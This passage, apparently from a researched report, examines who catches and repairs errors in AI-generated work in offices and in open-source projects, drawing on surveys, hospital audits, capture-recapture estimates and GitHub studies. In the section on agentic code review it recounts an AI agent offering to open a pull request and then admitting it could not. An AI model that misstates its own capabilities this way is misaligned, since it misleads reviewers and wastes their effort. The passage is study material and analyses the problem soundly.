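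Senders add to the problem by hiding that they used AI. In the survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries behind Lockey and Gillespie's article, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Both researchers receive funding from KPMG Australia, a consulting firm. If the analyst passed off AI-generated work as their own, a colleague who reports the wrong figure will report it as the analyst's mistake. A company could therefore log every error and still not know how many came from AI.

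*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) looks at what people hide and from whom, using 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had collected with an AI interviewer. One software developer said that the programmers shared their AI tools openly with one another but hid them completely from management. A medical student asked an AI tool questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor, and used it to check their assessment before presenting it. The senior doctor, whose job includes spotting and correcting a beginner's doubts, then heard only the confident version.

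The second kind of concealment matters most to an expert colleague, who uses signs of doubt to decide what to check. Van Nuenen and colleagues found it, or the possibility of it, in 30% of the interviews. In 93% of those cases the worker created or allowed the concealment, and in under 2% they tried to avoid it. These figures are uncertain because people described their own behaviour in chats of 10 to 15 minutes, a language model did most of the coding of the interviews, and the concealment was explicit in only 11% of the relevant interviews.

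Recipients can be just as discreet. The owner of a small handyman business realised that the firm's graphic designer was passing on AI output as her own work. The owner didn't confront her, but took on the extra work of writing more precise instructions, as if prompting the AI directly.

### Why quiet repair makes a system look reliable

A company can greatly underestimate its AI error rate when colleagues fix errors without recording them. Suppose a team produces 200 AI drafts in a quarter and 40 of them contain a serious error. Colleagues catch 30 of these, report 2 and fix the other 28 without telling anyone. The remaining 10 reach clients, who complain about 3. The company's records then show 5 bad drafts, an error rate of 2.5%, when the real rate is 20%.

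A manager who sees 2.5% may reasonably conclude that the drafts hardly need an expert reader and move the experts to other work. All 40 bad drafts then reach clients. If clients notice the same share as before, complaints rise from 3 to 12, and the model seems to have got worse even though it makes as many errors as before.

The same problem distorts comparisons between teams. A team with attentive colleagues will seem to have a better model than a team without them, even if both use the same one. When a team starts reporting the errors it catches, its figures get worse even though its work stays the same or improves. In the larger Sydney audit, the hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors. According to Macquarie University's summary, there was no relationship between the number of reported incidents and the actual error rate. Two hospitals are weak evidence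 of a general pattern, but they do show that a hospital can report few incidents and still make many errors.

Prescribing software also shows why a count of errors isn't enough to judge a system. According to *The safety of electronic prescribing*, the two systems caused 78 errors per 100 admissions but prevented about 220. A company's AI drafts might likewise contain more errors than its records show and still be worth having.

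### Estimating the errors nobody found

A company can estimate how many errors everyone missed by having two people check the same drafts separately. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers estimate a fish population by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. In the 1990s, software engineers began using the same calculation to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection.

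Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a batch of drafts and another finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If she finds 40% of errors in general, then her 20 errors are 40% of the total, which must be about 50:

total errors ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

Together they found 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain that neither saw. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. The usual margin of error puts the total between 38 and about 61, so anywhere from 0 to about 23 errors could remain.

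The calculation works only if both people see the same uncorrected drafts and neither knows what the other found. Informal checking doesn't meet these conditions, because the sender removes the errors they notice before a colleague sees the draft. The two lists of errors then have nothing in common, and the formula would divide by zero. To use it, a company has to set aside a sample of raw AI drafts and pay two people to check them, which is no longer informal checking.

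Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. The formula treats every error as equally easy to find, but some are harder for everyone. The table shows a batch with 80 errors, half easy and half hard, in which the checkers produce the same lists as before.

| | Errors present | First checker finds | Second checker finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 40 | 26 | 18 | 12 |
| Hard errors | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
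| All errors | 80 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The estimate is still 50 errors, but there are actually 80, so 42 remain instead of 12. The two checkers agree often because both find the easy errors, and the more they agree, the fewer remaining errors the formula estimates. Errors that neither person could ever notice, such as a missing region that neither knows should be in the report, don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

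The estimate can also be too high. If a finance expert checks only the totals and a lawyer checks only the legal claims, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will include hundreds of errors that don't exist. Both people therefore need to check the whole draft. When they do, they are more likely to miss the same errors than different ones, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

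The estimate is least accurate when both checkers use the same tool. Suppose both ask the same AI model to look for mistakes, and each finds 20 errors, 19 of them in common. The formula gives a total of 21, which is the number they have already found, no matter how many others the model cannot detect.

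## Who does the checking in offices?

Almost everything researchers know about who fixes colleagues' AI-made work in offices comes from surveys, and people can report only the bad work they noticed. Offices have no equivalent of the hospital audits, in which outsiders reviewed the same records as the staff.

### The workslop survey

The best-known survey introduced the word "workslop". BetterUp, a leadership coaching platform according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), ran it online with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers surveyed had received workslop in the past month. Each case took up an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time. They estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and 53% admitted to sending some.

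The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that peers were the main source of workslop, at 40%, while 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff. The Decoder doesn't account for the remaining 26%.

*Workslop*, a 2026 paper by Alex Liebscher and colleagues, gives similar figures from a representative survey of 962 US desk workers. The 38% who had received workslop lost around 3.4 hours a month to it. The average across all respondents was about 1.3 hours a month, or less than 1% of a full-time job. People were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say in how they used it, worked for an organisation that encouraged its use, or didn't feel safe speaking up at work.

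The two sets of figures don't fit together very well. If each case takes nearly two hours, 3.4 hours a month is about two cases. Two cases would be 15% of the work someone receives only if they received about 13 pieces a month, which is very few for an office job. The 15% was probably a rough estimate.

The researchers define workslop as AI-made work that lacks the substance to move a task forward, so an accurate but bloated memo counts. The returns report in the invented case might not count, because it was a useful draft with one badly wrong figure. The 40% therefore includes some work with no errors and leaves out errors in otherwise good work.

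The survey supports the idea that much of the repair goes unreported. Only 34% of recipients told a teammate or supervisor about the poor work they received, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports that some managers redid a subordinate's project themselves, others sent it back for heavy revision, and some people spent time worrying about how to tell a colleague that the work was poor.

### How much of that time is due to AI?

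Respondents reported their own time, and the researchers then converted it into money, at $186 a month for each affected worker. For a firm with 10,000 staff, the yearly total is roughly

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million,

which BetterUp gives as $9 million. Another of the company's pages, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, gives the $186 as a cost per employee, affected or not, but that would bring the total to over $22 million. Nobody measured a loss of $9 million at any firm. The figure assumes that the firm resembles the survey's sample and that every month resembles the one people were asked to remember.

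BetterUp calls the $9 million total a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover, but a comparison from the same research makes it look much too high. Liebscher, who works at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that recipients spent about 20 minutes more on each case than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. By that estimate, they would have spent around an hour and a half on the same work anyway. If only the extra 20 minutes counts as a cost of AI, the total falls to about $1.6 million. This figure is also uncertain because it depends on a comparison with work that nobody did.

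Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, argues that the cost estimate needs this kind of baseline because people made and repaired bad work long before AI, and those who produce slop with AI would probably have produced it without. Collins also objects that the survey asked about bad work people had noticed but not about good AI-assisted work that had saved them time. The 20-minute comparison partly answers the first objection but not the second.

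### What recipients think senders owe them

A study of Microsoft staff gives a better idea of what recipients object to. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 employees and then collected 1,534 valid survey responses in July and August 2026. An optional question asked what people considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the 991 usable answers, 187 (18.9%) described AI as shifting work onto recipients, who had to verify claims, sift through unnecessary text or redo the work when senders skipped their own checks.

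The 18.9% doesn't show how common this is. The question was about good manners, and these 187 people raised the problem unprompted, so others may have had the same experience but written about something else. On the other hand, only 10.7% of the 20,000 employees invited returned the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate complaints about AI.

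The table shows the main things respondents said a sender should do about checking and disclosure. One answer could mention several things.

| What the sender should do | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 630 (63.6%) |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 216 (21.8%) |
| Question the model's output instead of just accepting it | 165 (16.6%) |
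| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 118 (11.9%) |
| Put a person in charge of the check, and check more when more is at stake | 87 (8.8%) |
| Say what they checked and what is still unresolved | 48 (4.8%) |

Most people want the sender to check first. That is reasonable, but a sender who knows less than the recipient will still miss some errors. It works better to expect senders to understand what they share. If analysts shared only what they could explain, the analyst in the invented case would have had to work out why returns had supposedly tripled, and might have noticed that the column was wrong.

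Few respondents asked senders to say what they had checked, although this would help an expert colleague more than a "made with AI" label or a general warning. If the senior colleague knew that the analyst had compared every total with the ledger, she could spend her time looking for omissions. Fourteen respondents complained about senders who attach a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, which one described as "subcontracting the work to ME". Another 50 rejected the idea that people should disclose AI use at all, some because it had become too ordinary to mention.

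Some recipients also had to defend their own expertise against AI output. One respondent objected to a colleague who had asked an AI tool for a legal analysis in the respondent's own field and then used that analysis to argue with them. An expert in that position has to find the error and then convince the sender that it is an error.

### Looking for signs of care

When senders don't say how they handled a draft, recipients look for clues in the text. Choudhuri and colleagues call this the "forensics of care" and found it in 149 answers. In about half of these, respondents complained about work that clearly no one had reviewed. In the rest, they took stock phrases and formatting, such as long dashes, as signs of the same neglect.

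These clues show at best whether someone edited the prose. One sender can replace every dash but leave the €3.2 million in place, and another can check every number without changing the wording. Senders can also fake the signs of effort. Van Nuenen and colleagues found that making AI text pass as human takes work of its own, including hunting for telltale phrases and inserting a suitable number of mistakes. A recipient may therefore be reassured by a typo that the sender added on purpose.

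Recipients' own preferences may encourage senders to hide their use of AI. Fifty-nine of the Microsoft respondents wanted AI-supported work to sound like the sender, and some of them wanted no detectable trace of the tool. If a sender removes those traces without checking the content, the recipient loses a clue that might have made them suspicious.

Recipients also judge a draft by who sent it. One respondent said that after receiving slop they would be "on guard for any future work from that person". Judging by sender saves time, since nobody can check everything, and it worked fairly well when colleagues' drafts reflected their own ability. It works less well when a trusted colleague passes on a model's draft on an unfamiliar subject, because readers may check that draft less closely than others even though it needs more checking.

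Hardly anyone can check some kinds of AI output. A project lead quoted by Van Nuenen and colleagues had an AI note-taker that listed assigned tasks as unassigned and turned passing remarks into tasks. Only people who had been at the meeting could notice these errors. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which AI notes make it easier to skip meetings, which leaves fewer people able to challenge the notes.

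### Do senior people do more of it?

Two surveys suggest that managers are more likely than other staff to deal with colleagues' poor AI work. For its *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), the business website Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 US workers in April 2026 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload* (2026) compares the answers by rank. It found that 57% of managers had fixed or redone work from coworkers who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) and 63% of vice-presidents and top executives. In BetterUp's survey, 54% of managers and 38.5% of individual contributors reported receiving workslop, meaning poor AI work.

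One reason for the gap is that a manager with eight subordinates receives work from all eight, so the 18% of workslop that is sent upward goes to relatively few people. Managers may also be quicker to call a draft unacceptable, since judging their staff's work is part of the job. And to say that work "relied too heavily on AI", respondents have to decide why it was bad, which a recipient often can't know.

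The percentages in Founder Reports don't support its conclusion that managers bear most of the burden. At those rates, a firm with 10 managers and 50 other staff would have about 6 managers and 19 other employees who had fixed a colleague's AI work. Managers could still do most of the fixing if each did it far more often, but showing that would require figures on hours or cases. Where the ranks of both sender and recipient are known, most workslop also passes between peers, which is consistent with a load that is heavier for each manager but carried mainly by other staff.

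Some of managers' checking is formal review, because they have to approve their staff's work, and Founder Reports didn't separate this from informal checking. In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they review colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than fully human work. That figure also combines review that people have to do with closer checking that they choose to do.

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers are 6% more likely than either individual contributors or executives to pass on AI work carelessly. It suggests that checking is the first thing managers drop because their superiors want speed and their staff send them unverified work. If that is right, a draft that a manager has handled isn't necessarily safer than one that no manager has seen.

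### Fixing other people's output and checking one's own

A survey by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, seems to contradict all this. In *Stop Chasing AI Speed*, Workday psychologist Pavese reports that workers aged 25 to 34 make up 46% of those who verify and correct AI output the most. Pavese considers this share disproportionate but doesn't give the age group's share of the whole sample, so readers can't tell how large the excess is.

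The surveys probably measure different things. Founder Reports asked about fixing coworkers' output. Workday counted verification and correction of AI output in general, and Pavese describes the young workers as editors for machines, which sounds like checking output they requested themselves. People who use AI more have more output to check. A 28-year-old analyst could spend hours correcting a model's drafts and still pass on a few errors for a manager to find, which would fit both surveys' findings about who does more. The two groups also overlap, because plenty of managers are under 35.

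Glean's "botsitting" survey suggests that people spend far more time handling their own AI output than repairing a colleague's. Glean sells an AI platform that connects to a company's own data. Its research institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia, between December 2025 and January 2026. Hinds and colleagues define botsitting as the mostly unrecognised labour of making AI usable, and put it at 6.4 hours a week:

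| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging, such as prompting again after a bad answer | 1.7 |
| Everything else, including cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

People spend nearly all of this time on AI they are using themselves. Problems that one person's AI use creates for colleagues fall in the last row, which also includes switching between tools and totals 12 minutes a week. That is about 50 minutes a month, not far from the 1.3 hours a month implied by *Workslop*. The figures may be close partly by chance, because the surveys covered different workers and some respondents could have counted time on a colleague's draft as supervising or debugging. Still, the similarity is a reason not to quote the 6.4 hours as the time people spend repairing one another's work.

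The same survey found that 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and 30% did so at least weekly. The figures don't separate corrections to a colleague's work from corrections to the respondent's own. Weekly correction was about twice as common among heavy AI users (39%) as among light users (20%), which suggests that much of the corrected work was their own, though heavy users may also have colleagues who use AI heavily. Each incident took about 20 minutes, compared with nearly two hours in the BetterUp survey. BetterUp asked about "workslop", which probably led people to recall the worst cases, while this survey asked about any correction, including small ones.

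Glean's figure for careless sending also needs careful interpretation. Hinds and colleagues report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which they define as passing on AI work that they haven't verified, don't fully understand or can't stand behind. But they also treat using unapproved tools as a form of it, even though someone can thoroughly check a draft made with one. Two narrower survey answers are more informative for a recipient. Of those surveyed, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% said they had knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong.

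Epoch AI, a research group that doesn't sell workplace software, got more favourable results when it surveyed 1,106 employed US adults. They said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. Glean's respondents said that 36% of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI counted outputs while Glean counted sessions, since a user can restart a session twice and then use the final output as it is. A low rate of rework could also mean either that the output was good or that nobody looked closely.

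Each of the three vendors found a problem that its own product might solve. BetterUp sells coaching and reports that confident, optimistic AI users send less workslop. Workday blames job descriptions that companies haven't updated. Giving AI background information is the largest item in Glean's 6.4 hours, and the survey's press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), recommends grounding AI in a company's own information, which Glean's platform does. University researchers worked on both the BetterUp and Glean studies, and Hinds and colleagues list the weaknesses of self-reported data. The firms' commercial interests are more likely to have affected their choice of questions and headline totals than the answers. Workday's headline total, for example, is that 37% of the time AI saves is lost to rework. Glean also reports 37%, but as botsitting's share of all the time people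 spend with AI.

None of these surveys asked whether the person who fixed the work knew more about the subject than the person who sent it. They sorted people by job title, age or amount of AI use, and an expert colleague can be in any of those groups. The senior colleague in the invented case has nine years of experience with returns but isn't the analyst's manager. If she manages nobody, Founder Reports would count her among the 38%, along with people in their first month. One Microsoft respondent came closer to describing her, saying the coworkers they rely on most are those who "catch the wrong assumptions before it ships". Choudhuri and colleagues didn't ask who those coworkers were or how many other people relied on them.

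## Who does the checking in software projects?

In software projects, researchers can look up who checked what instead of relying on people's memories, as they do in offices. Many projects develop their code in public on GitHub, a website that records the author and date of every pull request (a proposed change to the code), review comment and commit (a saved set of changes). Someone's past commits are also a better guide to expertise than a job title, because they give some idea of how well that person knows the project.

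Most of the checking that researchers can count this way is formal review, because projects normally require someone with authority over the code to approve a pull request before it goes into the software. The work around the review is mostly informal. Nobody assigns an experienced developer to explain to a newcomer why the project avoids a certain library, or to rewrite a clumsy function because that is quicker than describing the problem. Such work may leave a comment but no record of the time it took, so counts of reviews miss part of what experienced developers do.

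The best evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. Much of the reviewing there falls to core contributors, the experienced developers who do most of a project's work and decide which changes to merge.

### What happened after Copilot arrived

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines how the work of core contributors changed when GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code to programmers, became available. GitHub released Copilot as a limited preview in June 2021 and endorsed it for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not yet for other common languages such as Java and C. The researchers studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft because Microsoft owns GitHub and Microsoft employees were among the few people with early access.

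The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Suppose Python developers went from 20 commits a month to 21 after the preview, while Java developers went from 20 to 25. Without Copilot, the Python developers would presumably have gained 5 as well, so the estimated effect of Copilot is −4 commits a month, even though they made more commits than before. The comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic. The estimate is wrong if the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without Copilot.

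The data covered 2,755 projects from July 2020 to July 2022. Projects in the Copilot languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. Rework, measured as commits added to a pull request after it was first submitted, also rose by 2.4% after adjusting for the number of pull requests. The researchers read this increase as a sign of lower quality, though stricter reviewers would produce the same result.

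They then followed 1,699 individual contributors and ranked them by number of commits in the year before the preview. They called the top quarter core contributors and everyone else peripheral. The table shows the estimated effect on each quarter. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews | Projects reviewed |
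|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +43.5%* | +17.7%* | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| Second quarter | +11.8%* | +7.9% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% | +1.3% |
| Top quarter (core) | −19.3%* | +6.7% | +6.5% | +5.4%* |

The least active contributors produced much more, while the core contributors made fewer commits and seem to have reviewed more. One would expect this pattern if AI helped less experienced people write code that experts then had to check.

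The 19% is the sum of two numbers in the main regression, which works in logarithms. The estimated effect on commits is 0.142 for peripheral contributors, and the effect for core contributors is 0.357 lower:

e^(0.142 − 0.357) − 1 = e^(−0.215) − 1 ≈ −19%.

The paper also reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% compared with everyone else's. This seems to be an error in converting the 0.357, which corresponds to a fall of about 30%.

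The rise in reviews is much less certain than the fall in commits. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the plausible range runs from a fall of 1% to a rise of 14%. There is better evidence that core contributors spread their reviews over more projects.

### Did reviewing cause the drop in commits?

Xu and colleagues estimate that an average core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. The two changes happened together, but the extra reviews look too few to explain the drop in commits, because each one would have had to displace about 16. Explaining and repairing other people's code, which the review count leaves out, could account for some of the gap, but the study didn't measure that work.

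Core contributors also didn't submit fewer pull requests. They may have put a similar amount of work into fewer, larger commits. In that case, their output fell by less than 19%.

A more serious problem is that some of the fall would probably have happened without Copilot. The top quarter includes people who had an unusually busy year, and they tend to do less in the next one, while people who had an unusually quiet year tend to do more. Regression to the mean, as this is called, would produce the same slope as the commits column in the table. A comparison with equally busy developers in other languages would cancel it out, but the published equations appear to compare core contributors in the Copilot languages with all contributors in the other languages, so at least part of the effect may remain. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for the reviews, because people coming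 off a busy year would presumably review less, too.

The researchers also couldn't tell who used Copilot, or whether the extra reviews were of AI-assisted code. And the Copilot of 2021 was far weaker than today's coding agents, which can open pull requests themselves. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can shift work towards a project's experts, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to projects in 2026.

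### Who reviews code written by agents?

Later studies look at agents directly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed code. Conversations had 11.8% more comments on average when humans reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed another human's.

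The 11.8% increase is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase amounts to about one extra comment for every five conversations. It also comes from only 6,519 conversations, 2.3% of the total. The number of comments is also a poor measure of effort, since a reviewer may spend an hour on the code before writing a single comment.

Some of the extra comments had little to do with the code. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to split off part of its change, and the agent offered to create a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer then asked it to say so before making such offers.

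Zhong and colleagues could only study conversations that took place, and most pull requests from agents don't seem to get one. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had only AI reviewers, and 15.9% had a human take part. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no written review comments on 90.6% of pull requests.

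In a second comparison, Duma and colleagues looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans', so human review in those projects was about equally uncommon whoever wrote the code. The researchers didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the similar rates could hide a difference in how much review agents' and humans' changes needed.

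About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. A project that counts every human comment as a sign of oversight will therefore include some that don't assess the code.

The records can also make checking look rarer than it is. A maintainer (someone who looks after a project) may read a change, run it and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to class such a pull request as unreviewed because they couldn't distinguish it from one that nobody had read. A maintainer who quietly repairs the code after merging it would be just as hard to spot. The 61.4% therefore can't be taken as the share of agent code that went unchecked.

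### Are more people sending in bad code?

Maintainers of open-source projects have complained about low-quality AI contributions from strangers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) checks these complaints against the records of 294 widely used projects. It uses activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast activity in 2025 if nothing had changed, then compares the forecast with what happened. It excludes accounts labelled as bots.

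Together, the projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, an excess of 6.8%, or fewer than two per project. But projects differed widely. At Kibana, a tool for displaying data, the weekly average rose from 364 pull requests in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That rise equals about a third of the 520, although it is measured against the previous year rather than the forecast.

The overall share of pull requests that projects merged fell by only about 1%, but the drop was much larger for people who contributed to a project exactly once. Their merge rate was 18.18% below the forecast, at roughly 41% instead of 50%.

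These figures only partly support the idea that the extra pull requests come from strangers. Of the 520 extra pull requests a week, about 25 came from one-time contributors and nearly all the rest from people who had contributed more than once. But repeat contributors aren't all trusted regulars, since someone who sends the same project five bad pull requests also counts as one. The merge rate for repeat contributors also fell, by 3.45%.

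The study also doesn't show that AI caused the changes. Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who had used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects unaffected by it. The merge rate could have fallen because the code got worse or because maintainers became quicker to reject newcomers. One maintainer they interviewed said the project closed pull requests that looked AI-generated. Closing them takes little time, so a lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean more work for maintainers.

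### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The burden is easier to see with security reports, because dismissing even a false one can take an expert who understands the code well enough to show that the supposed attack wouldn't work. Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. From 2019 until 31 January 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws.

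In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg described ending the bounty as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". But he wrote that it had attracted skilled researchers and certainly made curl better. Researchers reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities through it and received over $100,000.

Afroz and colleagues cite an account in which the share of valid reports of flaws in curl eventually fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. The same experts had to read all these reports, which left them less time to work on the code.

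AI made false reports easy to write, and the bug bounty gave people a reason to send them. The Curl project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith. The project still wanted valid reports and stopped only the payments. Curl is an extreme case, because colleagues in a company don't usually earn a reward for each draft they send, and they have to keep working with the recipient.

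### What makes AI code worth reviewing?

Reviewers often have to decide whether a pull request is worth their time before they know whether the code is right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls the quality that reviewers look for reviewability. A pull request is reviewable if it gives enough context and evidence, stays within a manageable scope, and has a person who will answer for it. Reviewability differs from correctness, since a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains what it is for. An author can also make an unfinished change easy to review by saying clearly what is missing.

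The study, published in October 2026, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had reviewed code. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The table shows respondents' most common conditions for starting a detailed review of an AI-written pull request, and their most common reasons for postponing or skipping the review. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Condition or reason | Respondents |
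|---|---|
| **Before starting** | |
| The automated tests pass | 66.5% |
| The description makes the purpose clear | 56.9% |
| A known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| **Reasons to postpone or skip** | |
| A vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| A very large change that isn't split into parts | 51.0% |
| A change in behaviour without tests | 51.0% |

Only 19.2% said that they applied the same entry conditions whoever wrote the code. Reviewers also said how likely they were to accept changes that passed all the tests, without further explanation. For example, 52.3% were likely to accept a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, if a human wrote it, but only 19.7% if AI did. This caution seems sensible, because the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also passed the automated checks. But the survey probably exaggerates the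 gap, because the question about AI code always came second and put more emphasis on the need for an explanation.

Experienced reviewers were about as cautious as newer ones. That doesn't mean they were equally good at finding errors, which the survey didn't test.

When a pull request lacks a rationale, proper testing or an owner, the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt". It resembles the verification burden, but it also includes work unrelated to finding errors, such as reconstructing what the author was trying to do.

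In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 6.8% that Afroz and colleagues measured, because the survey counted people who had noticed any increase and came later, when agents were more widely used.

Among respondents, 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem and 34.8% called them a minor issue. Although these groups add up to 60.7%, it would be wrong to say that most reviewers are struggling with such submissions.

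All these percentages come from people who chose to answer. The researchers found public email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. People annoyed by AI code may have been more willing to take part. Some questions referred to "low-effort" submissions from the outset, and the researchers accept that this wording may have influenced the answers.

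### When reviewers stop teaching

Code review has also been a way to teach newcomers, but reviewers seem less willing to teach when they suspect that a model wrote the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 128 people gave usable answers about how the author's effort affected their own. Of these, 57.0% said they put more into a review when the author had visibly put work into the code. When code seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45.3% described checking it more like an auditor. One objected to being treated as a "human debugger" who fixes the mistakes of someone's bot.

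The review conversations collected by Zhong and colleagues show something similar. When people reviewed human code, 31% of their opening comments were questions meant to understand it, such as why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were also more likely to tell the author what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. Reviewers have little reason to teach an agent that won't remember the lesson, but a person may be using that agent and could have learned from the explanation.

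Mentors also learn less about newcomers who submit AI-written code. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who used to see from a contributor's code what had confused the contributor and which decisions had been hard. With AI-written code, those gaps were "smeared". The mentor asked, "am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?" Fluent office drafts hide the same signs, but here the loss affects teaching as well as checking, because a reviewer can't clear up confusion that the code doesn't show.

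When a newcomer's pull request looks like unmodified AI output, 55.6% of the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change, while only 12.6% would close the request. The reviewers also cared far more about how newcomers behaved during the review than about their reputation. A professional response to the first feedback mattered a lot to 82.4% of them, and an active GitHub profile to only 23.4%. Asking for an explanation is a good test, but somebody still has to ask and judge the answer. Some projects now have written policies on AI code that make such requests routine.

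### Do AI reviewers reduce the load?

AI agents now do a lot of reviewing, which could leave less for people to do. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents started 55.7% of the review conversations. These projects aren't typical, because the researchers included only those in which agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests. Across GitHub, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found an AI review on only 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. But the number rose from about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third.

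Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found that 28.7% were wrong in a sample of the agents' unadopted suggestions that had received replies. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the issue in a different way, so the suggestion may still have been useful.

The adoption rates make the agents look less useful than they were, because agents made many more suggestions:

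| Reviewer | Suggestions | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 88,011 | about 14,600 | about 73,400 |
| Humans | 25,673 | about 14,500 | about 11,200 |

Agents and humans contributed about the same number of adopted suggestions, but developers had to deal with five unadopted suggestions for each one they used from the agents, compared with fewer than one from human reviewers. Over 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements to the code. Unlike human reviewers, the agents rarely asked what a change was for or passed on knowledge about the project.

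Whether an AI reviewer saves core contributors time depends on who sorts through its suggestions. If the person who submitted a pull request deals with them first, the core contributor may receive cleaner code and have less to check. But the AI reviewer adds work if the core contributor has to judge its suggestions as well as the code. None of these studies measured how many hours human reviewers spent with and without an AI reviewer. Duma and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, with less manual effort in some cases but also more comments and no faster reviews.

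Practitioners are divided as well. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people in open source whether their projects were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter, and 48% said yes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 200 people described how their reviewing had changed. Most were running more checks themselves or asking more of the author, and only 18 mentioned using AI to help.

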